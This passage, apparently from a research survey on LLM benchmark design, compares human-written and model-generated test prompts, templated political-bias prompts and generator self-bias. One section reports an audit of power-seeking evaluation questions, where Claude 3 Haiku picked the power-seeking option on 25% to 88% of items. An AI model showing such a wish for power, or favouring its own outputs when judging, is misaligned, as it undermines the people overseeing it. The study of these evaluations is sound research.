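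Tests that do not resemble conversations can also match the voters' order. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as formatting rules. In Pombal and colleagues' study, it ranked 196 pairs of models in the same order as the voters for English, two fewer than the generated set.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) repeated the comparison with 23 models and Arena's style-controlled ranking of April 2025. IFEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.919 with that ranking, slightly above Arena-Hard's 0.905. The paper's own benchmark, AlignEval, scores a model only on how well it can pick the better of two existing answers, not on its own answers to users, and one version still reached 0.885.

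Models that do better on one task tend to do better on most others, so very different tests produce similar rankings. A high correlation with Arena is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's prompts resemble real requests or cover them well. A low correlation is stronger evidence of a problem, though the problem may be the judge rather than the prompts.

### Newer models

Agreement has been lower in studies with newer models. Liu and colleagues found that every chat benchmark they tested correlated less with Arena than its makers had reported. Among the well-known benchmarks, AlpacaEval fell furthest, to a correlation of 0.761, or 0.746 with its length correction. Style-controlled Arena-Hard, the version that had produced the 98.6% figure, reached 0.882, but the Arena ranking used here wasn't limited to hard prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models in their study are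 harder to rank.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested the newer Arena-Hard 2.0 with 22 models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's τ with the human voters' ranking averaged 0.48, which means that about 74% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The equivalent figure for the original Arena-Hard result is 90%. The models, prompts and judge had all changed, so the drop can't be clearly attributed to any one of them.

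Part of the problem is the fixed opponent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of the 22 models as the opponent in turn, and τ ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The worst choice was o3, the strongest model in the group, and a middling opponent works better. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't help to rank the others.

But a better opponent doesn't remove all the disagreement with voters. When five judges compared every model with every other, τ was still only 0.33 to 0.51. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using 750 prompts instead of 50 made these all-pairs rankings more stable but, on average, not much closer to the voters' rankings. Again, the disagreement looks more like a lasting difference between the judge and the voters than noise.

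For models that perform similarly, 750 prompts are too few to detect the difference reliably. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the opponent differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a tester needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since many prompts give both models the same result, the benchmark would need about 1,000 prompts in total with the best opponent and almost 1,400 with o3. If the figure is 60% rather than 55%, about 250 to 340 prompts in total are enough.

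Neither study includes models from 2026. Today's leading models may well be even harder to rank, but confirming this would require repeating the test on them.

### What voters can't tell a tester

A benchmark that matched the human rankings perfectly would also reproduce any flaws in the votes. Li and colleagues found that length was the style feature that most influenced voters. Voters also can't always tell whether an answer is correct, especially if they asked because they didn't know. A tenant asking about deposit law, for example, may vote for a confident answer over an accurate one. Liu and colleagues use Arena for lack of a better alternative, but say it isn't a true gold standard because its data collection is opaque and it may be biased. Developers have also had unequal access to its data.

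A benchmark that disagrees with voters may sometimes be right. If it tests legal accuracy and ranks a model that gives blunt, correct answers above one that gives charming, careless ones, its makers should want a lower correlation with Arena.

Agreement on the order of models also doesn't show how often they fail. Suppose three models give seriously wrong advice to 1, 2 and 20 of every 1,000 tenants who ask about a deposit, and a benchmark of difficult deposit questions finds failure rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. The benchmark ranks the models correctly, with a Spearman correlation of 1, but overstates the best model's failure rate a hundredfold. The order may be enough for a landlords' association choosing a chatbot, but anyone deciding whether the best model is safe enough to release needs the failure rate. Estimating that rate requires prompts that resemble real requests in ways that can't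 be checked by comparing rankings.

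## Experiments that compare prompt sources on the same trait

To measure how much a test's result depends on who or what wrote its items, a researcher has to keep the intended trait fixed and change only the writer. Several studies come close to this, mostly with exam-like questions rather than chat messages.

### Valid questions that turn out easier

For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had a model remake two reading tests that people had written. In both, the model under test reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. CondaQA tests whether it understands negation. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as how many yards longer the last touchdown in a football game was than the first. Both tests include edited versions of their passages or questions to catch models that answer by matching keywords. One CondaQA passage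 describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything a man owned except his guitar and his car. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, which changes the answer to whether he could still use it.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new items, and one of the researchers checked whether they followed the original rules. When the model was given the crowdworkers' instructions, at most a quarter of its CondaQA questions were valid. Gill and colleagues then wrote new instructions, generated eight questions per passage and used further model calls to reject those that broke a rule. This raised the valid share to 72.8% for CondaQA questions and 88.7% for DROP questions. The valid share of edits ranged from 65% (adding a reasoning step to a DROP question) to 98% (undoing a negation in a CondaQA passage).

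In trials of 16 questions, a list of reasoning types helped raise the share of valid questions for DROP from 44% to 75%, but a similar list lowered it for CondaQA from 81% to 38%.

Sixteen language researchers then compared generated items with the human originals and chose the one that better followed the rules. They chose the generated item more often in five of six categories, but usually by a small margin. For CondaQA questions, they preferred the generated one in 11 of 31 comparisons and the human one in 10, and rated the rest as ties. Among the 15 pairs in which the researcher and one of the study's authors both considered the generated question valid, the researchers preferred the generated question in 8 and the human one in 3. That filter favors the generated questions because it removes invalid ones from their side but not from the human side. The researchers considered only 58%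 of the human questions valid, compared with 65% of the generated ones.

Gill and colleagues next gave valid items from both sources to five models. To remove ambiguous questions, they had three people answer each generated one and kept it only if at least two agreed. The CondaQA figures in the table are percentages of correct answers. The DROP figures also include partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

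| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by up to 14 points on CondaQA and by 17 to 24 points on DROP. But Llama barely improved on single CondaQA questions, and it answered correctly for all four versions of a passage in 36% of the generated cases, compared with 51% of the human-written ones.

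A pair of questions about the same passage suggests why the generated set is easier. The passage says that the southern pole star lies more than one degree from the pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use the star to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. Answering it requires both facts. GPT-4-Turbo's question is whether the star would be reliable under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, which anyone can answer without reading the passage. Human CondaQA questions were also longer, averaging 27 words against 18 for the generated ones.

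The DROP gap probably overstates the difference between human-written and generated questions. DROP's question writers had to find questions that an older model couldn't answer, while GPT-4-Turbo's questions didn't have to meet that requirement. The human sample was also unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 other DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated set. Gill and colleagues checked whether a high share of numerical answers explained the difficulty and concluded that it didn't.

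They also report that the generated version of CondaQA ranks the models differently, and conclude that such sets can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. GPT-4o moved from last place on the human questions to first on the generated ones, but the generated set had only about 60 questions, so each was worth nearly two points. When Gill and colleagues repeated the test with a separate chat for each passage, GPT-4o came second on the human questions and tied for second on the generated ones, while Qwen moved from last to first. On DROP, both sources ranked the five models in the same order. The evidence that the sources differ in difficulty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rank models differently.

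Models may write easy questions partly because they are poor judges of difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had models label the difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. All of them were poor at identifying the hard items, and GPT 5.4, the newest, tended to rate items as easier than they were. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that asking a model for harder questions barely increases their difficulty. Gill and colleagues also suspect their own method, since the step-by-step instructions that made the questions valid may have made them simpler.

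A judge model can give a problem high scores for clarity, well-posedness and depth of reasoning even if the problem isn't hard for the models being tested. For *CHIMERA* (2026), o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked science and mathematics problems by these criteria. On average, both ranked problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above those from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by human experts.

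### Power-seeking on human and model items

Questions about a model's behaviour have no correct answer, so they can't be too easy in the same sense, but the results can still depend heavily on who wrote them. The tests that Perez and colleagues published in 2022 include about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 traits, such as a wish for power. One option in each question counts as showing the trait. People wrote about a third of these questions, and an early version of Claude wrote the rest.

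Researchers who audited this data in 2024 gave both the human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If the two sets measured the same trait equally well, each model should have shown the trait about equally often on both. Instead, the average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

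The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. The auditors calculated significance from repeated runs of the same questions, so the test rules out randomness in the model's answers as the cause. It doesn't show how much the result would change if the same author wrote another batch of questions.

To find out where the gap came from, the auditors generated new questions with a newer, stronger model, using the original descriptions of the traits. They also extracted common topics from the human-written questions, such as being supervised or the appeal of power, and told the model to write about those. The average gap then shrank to 2 to 3 points. The newer model explained part of the change, but the gap shrank this far only when the topics matched. Evidently, a question writer given only a short description of a trait can choose situations in which a model is much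 more or much less likely to show it.

The new questions could match the human ones and still be wrong. GPT-4o mini graded the original questions for quality and gave the human-written ones an average of 7.2 out of 10 and the model-written ones 8.1. Those grades depend on the auditors' scoring rules, which favoured questions about what a model would do over questions about its stated preferences. But the auditors also read the data themselves and found wrong answer keys, missing options and unrealistic scenarios, with flaws in both sources. They dropped the human topics from their final version because the human writers had also left out topics. The human-written set therefore can't automatically be treated as correct, and this comparison doesn't show whether 25% or 88% was the better estimate for Haiku.

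### Templates cut from real messages

A template seems to solve the problem of uncontrolled situations, because the researcher changes only what goes in the slot. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, the largest chat test of this kind, to find out which political positions models take when people ask for help with writing. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations, including LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and used filters and classifiers to reduce these to 8,700 requests for a text on a political issue.

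Four graduate students then replaced the issue in each message with a placeholder. They also removed the user's stance, because the researchers wanted to control that themselves, but kept the rest of the wording, including typos. For example, one user had requested a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment that used an insulting line about him. The students deleted "positive" and the insult, leaving the template "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

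This left 3,916 different templates. The team combined them with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad":

$$3{,}916 \times 212 \times 3 = 2{,}490{,}576 \text{ prompts}$$

With 1,000 of the templates, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 neutral issues. That stance was balanced on 69 of these issues and for or against on the other 111. A consistent stance is welcome on some issues, such as domestic violence. But all eight models that Röttger and colleagues tested were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters in the United States on 17 of 20 disputed issues for which they had polling data from a voting website.

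Using so many templates prevents a result from depending on one odd request. It does nothing about the wording in the slot. As a rough model, suppose that a measured lean is the sum of the model's own lean $m$, the effect $s$ of the slot's wording and the effects $t_i$ of $n$ templates:

$$\text{measured lean} = m + s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

The odd effects of individual templates tend to cancel out as more templates are added, but $s$ stays the same because the same words fill the slot every time.

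### Neutral prompts that aren't neutral

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tests how much this matters by building two sets of prompts for the same purpose. Each set has 2,700 prompts on six topics: climate change, immigration, AI adoption, and the Israel–Palestine, Russia–Ukraine and US/Israel–Iran conflicts. A third of the prompts request information, a third request or voice an opinion, and a third ask the model to write a text. The user is neutral in a third of the prompts and takes one of the two sides in the rest. Each set has 50 prompts for each of the 54 combinations of topic, prompt type and stance.

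For the templated set, Chalkidis took 50 templates for each purpose from real messages and wrote the phrases to fill their slots. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set from instructions that included a description of both sides of each debate, words each side tends to use, and 20 real messages on the topic as seed prompts.

Three judge models rated every answer from 1 (entirely on one side) to 5 (entirely on the other), and each answer got the majority rating. The lean is the average rating minus 3, so it runs from −2 to +2, and 0 is neutral. The table shows GPT 5.4 mini's lean when the user was supposed to be neutral. A negative value means a lean towards urgent action on climate change or towards openness on immigration. For the war, a positive value means a lean towards Ukraine.

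| Topic | Purpose | Templated | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| | Opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| | Writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine | Information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| | Opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| | Writing | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Immigration | Information | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| | Opinion | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| | Writing | −0.46 | 0.00 |

With the templates, GPT 5.4 mini appears to strongly favour urgent climate action even when a neutral user just wants information. With the generated prompts, it appears to favour it only slightly. Across all 18 neutral combinations, its answers were on average 0.48 from neutral with the templates and 0.07 with the generated prompts. Climate and Ukraine account for 85% of the total difference between the two methods. Grok 4.3 showed the same pattern, with averages of 0.36 for the templates and 0.05 for the generated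 prompts.

The text in the slot implies a stance because it has to name the topic, fit grammatically into every template, and still make sense when the researcher adds "being justified" or "not being justified". For example, a researcher measuring how models treat tenants and landlords might use the template "Tell me about [issue]" and fill the slot with "landlords keeping deposits to pay for repainting", so that "being fair" or "being unfair" can follow. Without either ending, the prompt is supposed to be neutral, but it already describes what a tenant would complain about. A model that responds with the tenant's rights may be answering that complaint rather than showing its own bias.

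Chalkidis's neutral phrase for climate, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", implies that there should be a response. The phrase for the war was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". The phrase for immigration, "the economic, cultural, and social effects of immigration", doesn't imply that the effects are good or bad, and two of its three results are close to zero. Chalkidis had already rejected "the severity of the climate change" as too suggestive, and that phrase produced even more one-sided answers.

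Two human annotators labelled the stance of 150 prompts without knowing which stance was intended. Their chance-corrected agreement with the intended stance was 0.97 for generated prompts, 0.84 for real ones and 0.69 for templated ones. Some generated prompts were too vague, though, mentioning only "the war", and Claude had to make them more specific before the main test.

Templated prompts can also hide a model's lean. When the prompts were supposed to request a pro-Israel text, GPT 5.4 mini's answers leaned towards Israel with generated prompts (−1.02) but barely did with templated ones (−0.06). Chalkidis attributes this to templates such as "Write a reply to an article about X", which don't specify what the reply should argue. When the user took a side, the two methods differed by 0.41 on average, in no consistent direction.

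The two sets differ in what they ask about as well as in wording, so the results don't show that the generated prompts reveal the model's true lean. One of the published neutral prompts from Claude is "What was the Kyoto Protocol?", and another asks the model to explain the Budapest Memorandum, a 1994 agreement on Ukraine's security. A model can answer both with a few facts and has little opportunity to take sides, whereas a template that mentions the right policy response raises the disputed question directly. Some of the 1.2-point gap on climate may therefore come from how contested the questions are rather than from slanted wording. A generated set that asked neutral questions about the same disputed points would separate these explanations.

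### Realism without a real baseline

Chalkidis favours the generated prompts partly because they look more like real ones. Three people and three models ranked the prompts in 120 sets by how likely a real person was to have typed them, with ties allowed. Each set had one prompt from each of the three sources, all with the same topic, purpose and stance. A lower average rank means the prompts were judged more realistic.

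| Source | Average rank, people | Average rank, models |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| Generated | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Templated | 1.53 | 2.26 |

The human annotators' average ranks are low because 83% of their rankings contained ties, and in 37% all three prompts shared first place. The annotators also agreed with each other less than the models did (0.21 versus 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). The near-identical ranks for real and generated prompts could mean that Claude imitates users very well, or that these annotators couldn't tell them apart. All three annotators work on AI-related topics, so they may not be typical readers.

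The design somewhat favored the generated prompts. The annotator guidelines listed casual language, missing context and informal spelling as possible signs of a real person, and Claude had been instructed to write casual, blunt messages with informal grammar. The ranking therefore partly measures how well Claude followed Chalkidis's idea of a real message. The result for templates is more convincing, because both people and models ranked them last, even for writing tasks, where templates work best.

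Chalkidis decided against giving the real prompts to the same models, the obvious way to settle which method is more accurate, because there were too few real prompts. The logs yielded 1,313 relevant messages, and only four were about the recent conflict with Iran, which most of the data predates. Of the 54 combinations, most had fewer than 20 real prompts and only seven had more than 50. Opinions were also lopsided. On immigration, 44 opinion messages took the restrictive side and ten took the other.

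So the experiment shows that the two methods produce different results, but it can't show which is closer to real traffic. A smaller comparison looks feasible. The seven well-filled combinations are all neutral, and neutral prompts are where the methods disagree in a consistent direction. One of these combinations, neutral requests for information about climate change, has 104 real messages, twice as many as in either constructed set. After setting aside the messages that Claude saw as seeds, a researcher could still measure the lean on the rest and see whether it is nearer to −1.63 or −0.39. The answer would apply to the users in the older logs rather than to all of today's chat model users.

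### Questions written from documents

The comparison is simpler for questions with an answer key, since there is a human-written set to match. The most encouraging figure of this kind is Majurski and Matuszek's correlation of 0.91 between model rankings on human-written and document-based questions. It applies to multiple-choice questions pooled from several generators. With open-ended questions, which are closer to chat, the correlation fell to 0.61. This finding clearly depends on the format, although Majurski and Matuszek say that none of their findings do.

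Agreement on the models' actual scores was also weaker than agreement on their order. For multiple choice, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74. The correlation was 0.82 for questions generated by Llama-4-Maverick but 0.28 for those generated by GPT-4.1-mini, because nearly every model got almost all of GPT-4.1-mini's questions right.

Majurski and Matuszek suspect that very long questions give too much away, while the generated questions in Gill and colleagues' study were easier and shorter. Both can be true because the tests differ. In CondaQA the model is given the passage, and a longer question usually adds conditions to check against the text. In the document-based tests the model has to answer from memory, and extra detail in the question can help it recall the answer. A tester who shortens or lengthens questions to change their difficulty should therefore check the effect first.

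As a harder test, Majurski and Matuszek tried to reproduce six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a more demanding version of MMLU, from free textbooks. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.78 and rankings at 0.83, although the topics of the questions didn't match. They read 120 of the generated questions and found 111 fully correct. One of the faulty questions required models to describe how "the text" characterises the coating on the Statue of Liberty, but the models couldn't see that text. Because about 7.5% of the questions are faulty, a model that makes no mistakes may still score below 100%.

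A related experiment kept the questions fixed and changed the source of the answers that models had to analyse. Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024), in *MIMDE*, collected answers to five policy questions from over 1,000 people and had several models write similar ones. They then tested 20 models on extracting the main points from each set. The models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.71, but the synthetic answers failed to capture how hard it is to match those points to individual responses. The generator had to include one to three points in each answer, picked at random, which gave an average of 2.0. People averaged about 1.3, so the synthetic answers contained too many points even though the generator's instructions included real examples.

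*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) combines 12,702 generated reading questions, spread over six levels of depth, with 10,389 that people had already written for readers of the same collection. The generated questions allow an even comparison between levels, and the human-written ones help check whether the patterns persist. This is a good design for any test with a suitable human-written set, as long as the researchers report the two results separately.

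### Validity, difficulty and measured level

An item is valid if it tests the intended trait. Its difficulty is how likely models are to fail it. The measured level is the score or rate that a whole set of items produces. A check on validity doesn't settle the other two, as a simple model from test theory can show. Suppose a model with ability $\theta$ answers an item of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

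$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

and every item in two sets is valid. The stronger model has $\theta = 1$ and the weaker one $\theta = 0$. On a set with $b = 0$, they score 73% and 50%. On an easier set with $b = -3$, they score 98% and 95%. The order is the same, but the easier set makes the models look almost equal.

The same formula can describe behaviour if $b$ stands for how strongly a situation discourages the trait. A change of about 3 in $b$ is enough to move the same model from 25% to 88%, the two results for Claude 3 Haiku. A tester can correct for difficulty in an exam by giving both sets of questions to the same models and rescaling the scores, but rescaling behaviour scores only helps if one of the prompt sets already has the right mix of situations.

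For example, an assistant might give wrong advice on 2% of tenants' deposit questions that name the country and 30% of those that don't. Both kinds are valid, but a test set with only one kind can't show how often real tenants get wrong advice.

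## Whether a generated test favours the model that wrote it

A single model can both write and grade a test, as GPT-4 did with the Vicuna questions. This risks generator self-bias, the tendency of a generated test to favour the model that wrote it. If Claude writes 500 prompts and ranks first on them, it may be the best model, or the prompts may be easier for it than for the other models.

### A biased judge and a biased question writer

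A generated test can favour the model that wrote it for two separate reasons. A model acting as judge may rate its own answers higher, whoever wrote the questions. The model that writes the questions may also choose ones that it can answer well. For example, a model that answers accurately on English deposit law but poorly on Texan law may write mostly about English tenants, and would then score well even with a fair judge.

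Researchers have spent longer studying whether models favour themselves as judges, with mixed results. *Play Favorites* (2025) allowed for some judges being stricter than others and still found that judges favour themselves and related models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed no clear preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text. It also cites evidence that strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. A tester therefore can't assume either way whether a judge favours itself.

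### Three models that test each other

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the two faults by using translation, which a program can score without an LLM judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, such as Bemba (spoken in Zambia) to English. The generation prompt came from Zero-shot Benchmarking and had slots for topic, style and length. All three models then translated every text.

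In one condition, a separate scoring program, MetricX-QE, rated the translations, so only the writing of the test texts could introduce bias. In another, the model that wrote the texts also rated the translations. A third condition used texts written by people to test for bias in the judging alone.

For each text, the team turned the scores into ranks, where 1 is best, and averaged them. If $\theta_{i,j}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on model $j$'s test and there are $n$ models, the self-bias of model $i$ is

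$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\theta_{i,j}$$

A negative value means the model ranks itself better than its peers rank it. The table shows the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo.

| Model that wrote and judged the test | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
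| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Claude ranks itself 1.123, and its peers rank it 1.564 and 1.782, an average of 1.673. Its bias is 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550. Every model comes first on its own test. Claude would come last of the three if only the peers' ranks counted.

The paper's caption describes these ranks as results for judging alone, but the column headings and main text refer to models that both wrote and judged. The headings and main text are correct, because the biases calculated from these ranks match the published figures for the combined condition.

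| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged only, on human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote and judged | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the texts gave each model an advantage of about a tenth to a quarter of a rank. The advantage was significantly larger when the model also judged. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's results fit that conclusion well. For Gemini and GPT, the combined bias is smaller than the bias from judging alone. The judging-only condition used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but judging looks like the larger source of bias for all three models.

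### Why the peers may be wrong

The formula uses the average of two peers' results as the correct rank. If one peer's test is biased, the formula can assign that bias to the wrong model. On the Bemba texts, GPT's test gave GPT an average rank of 1.18, Gemini's gave it nearly the same rank, 1.21, and Claude's gave it 1.54. GPT's measured bias of about −0.2 therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between its test and Claude's. This could mean that GPT's test favours GPT or that Claude's test ranks GPT too low.

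The formula also can't detect a preference that all three models share. A parallel from search engines suggests this can matter. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that search systems built on language models scored higher when a language model, rather than a person, judged which results were relevant.

MetricX-QE solves part of the problem, because the same program scores all three sets of texts and any constant bias towards one model's translations largely cancels out. But the reference point is still a model's rank on texts that two other models wrote. Human ratings of the same translations would be a better standard, and Xu and colleagues leave those to future work.

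### Repetitive text as a possible cause

Xu and colleagues suspect that a model reuses a few patterns when it writes in a language it handles poorly, and that these patterns suit the same model's translation and judging. To test this, they compared each text with the five most similar texts from each model, using a measure of shared character sequences. GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against GPT's other texts and about 32 against Gemini's and Claude's, even though GPT's texts covered different topics. The gap mostly disappeared when the models wrote in English.

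Gemini got stuck repeating itself in 22.3% of its Bemba and Aymara texts and GPT in 5.8%, while Claude never did. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini's translation drops the repetition and finishes the sentence sensibly.

Xu and colleagues argue that models repair their own broken texts better than others do, but the numbers are small. The published percentages imply that Gemini left the repetition in 47 of its 52 broken Aymara texts, while GPT and Claude each left it in 49 of them. GPT was the worst of the three at repairing its own Aymara texts. Claude also wrote no broken texts, so they can't explain its bias.

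Having a model write a reference translation along with each text may add to the bias, because the model can avoid texts that are hard for it to translate. Gemini's Bemba texts were much easier to translate when it wrote both. But the bias persisted when the models wrote only the source texts.

The best evidence for the proposed cause is an experiment with a diversity filter. From each model's 200 texts in Bemba and in Aymara, the team selected the 50 most like the model's other texts, the 50 least like them, and 50 chosen at random. The table shows the bias from writing alone.

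| Texts used | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Least alike | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

More varied texts reduce the bias. Testers would not choose the most repetitive texts, so the practical gain is the difference between the last two rows, or 0.04 to 0.10 of a rank. To get it, a tester has to generate four times as many texts as the test needs. When the models that wrote the texts also judged, filtering reduced Gemini's bias from −0.342 with random texts to −0.250 but barely changed GPT's or Claude's.

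The direction of translation made a larger difference. Claude's combined bias was −0.62 from Bemba into English and +0.14 from English into Bemba. This fits the theory, since models write more varied English than Bemba. But the same asymmetry appears when models only judge translations of human-written texts, where GPT's bias was −0.44 into English and +0.05 out of English. The models' repetitive writing can't explain this, so something about judging English translations must also contribute.

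### Small effects on English and Korean chat prompts

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with open-ended chat prompts. Each model wrote the prompts and judged the answers. Some prompts were quite strange, such as an English one about finance that included the question "what unseen current shapes the City's final line?"

| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
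| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean and much stronger in Bemba and Aymara. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's bias is about −0.2 in all three languages in the table, including English, where poor command of the language can hardly explain it.

The chat test had no equivalent of MetricX-QE, so GPT's bias could come entirely from its judging. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that writing English chat prompts gives a model an advantage.

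A small measured bias can also mean that a test is too easy. When the three models translated Chinese into English, Gemini gave each an average score of at least 5.998 out of 6, which left almost no room for favouritism.

### Wrong answer keys

Self-bias can also arise in tests with an answer key. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SILENCER* with seven models and their own question generator, BenchMaker. They used human-made tests as the standard instead of peer rankings.

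They first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, so that an easy test doesn't make everyone look biased. Self-bias is this relative score on the model's own test minus its relative score on the human-made test. Suppose a model gets 80% on its own test, where the average is 64%, and 69% on the human-made test, where the average is 60%. Its relative scores are 1.25 and 1.15, so its self-bias is 0.10. (Here a positive number means favouritism, the reverse of Xu and colleagues' convention.)

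The seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To find the sources of this bias, the team changed one part of the human-made test at a time, or used the model's own questions with o3-mini in place of human editors and annotators.

| Source of bias | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | The key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
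| Choice of questions | Its own questions, which o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | A rewording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three effects add up to more than the total, so they overlap, but wrong answer keys are clearly the main source. If a model has wrongly learned that landlords can keep a deposit for three months, it may put that in the key and give the same answer when it takes the test. The test then marks this model right and better-informed models wrong.

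A short proof shows why this helps models on average. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$, and let there be $T$ models. $E_{\text{own}}$ is their average expected score when each model writes its own key, and $E_{\text{any}}$ is the average when a randomly chosen model writes it. Then

$$E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y \left(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\right)^2 \geq 0$$

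If one model answers yes to a yes/no question 80% of the time and another does so 40% of the time, they score 60% on average with their own answer keys and 52% with a randomly chosen model's key, whatever the correct answer is. The proof concerns the average, so an individual model can still score higher with another model's key.

Open-ended chat prompts have no answer key, so they avoid the largest source of bias in this study. The choice and style of the questions can still introduce bias, but both effects were small. However, the judge replaces the key, and its grades may reflect its own misconceptions.

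The human-made standard also has a weakness, because some of the seven models had probably seen its questions in training. This raises those models' scores on the human-made test, which makes them look less biased on their own tests. It also raises the average that the other models' scores are divided by, which makes the other models look more biased.

### Pooling several generators

Yuan and colleagues propose four remedies, which they combine under the name Silencer:

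1. Each generator merges the lists of topics and other attributes that all the generators have proposed, and writes its questions from the merged list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer the question, and the original writer uses their answers to correct its key.
4. The questions go into a common pool, where some generators contribute more than others.

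All generators start with equal weight in the pool. The algorithm measures how well the results on each generator's questions correlate with the results on the whole pool, gives more weight to generators with a high correlation, and repeats this until the weights settle. The table shows the effect in mathematics.

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no remedies | 0.121 | 0.786 |
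| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Steps 1 to 3 and an equal pool | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All four steps | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across all the tasks and two generation methods, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 on average, and the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The full method uses about 30% more tokens.

Pooling accounts for most of the reduction in a model's advantage, because it dilutes the model's own questions with questions from other models. If a model has an advantage of 0.10 on its own questions and none on the rest, an equal pool from three generators leaves it with about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. With only three generators, the weights barely helped (0.030). A tester with a small budget could therefore skip the algorithm and take the same number of questions from each of several models.

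Pooling questions from several models leaves those models with only a small advantage over a model that contributed none. It doesn't protect against a fault that most of the generators share, and the weights could make such a fault worse because they reward agreement with the majority.

### Replications and disputes in 2026

*RankJudge* (2026) is the clearest replication. It measures how well 21 models can judge conversations. A generator writes pairs of conversations and plants a flaw in one of each pair, and the model under test has to find it. GPT-5.5 wrote the original set and came second. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models kept almost the same order (Spearman correlation 0.979).

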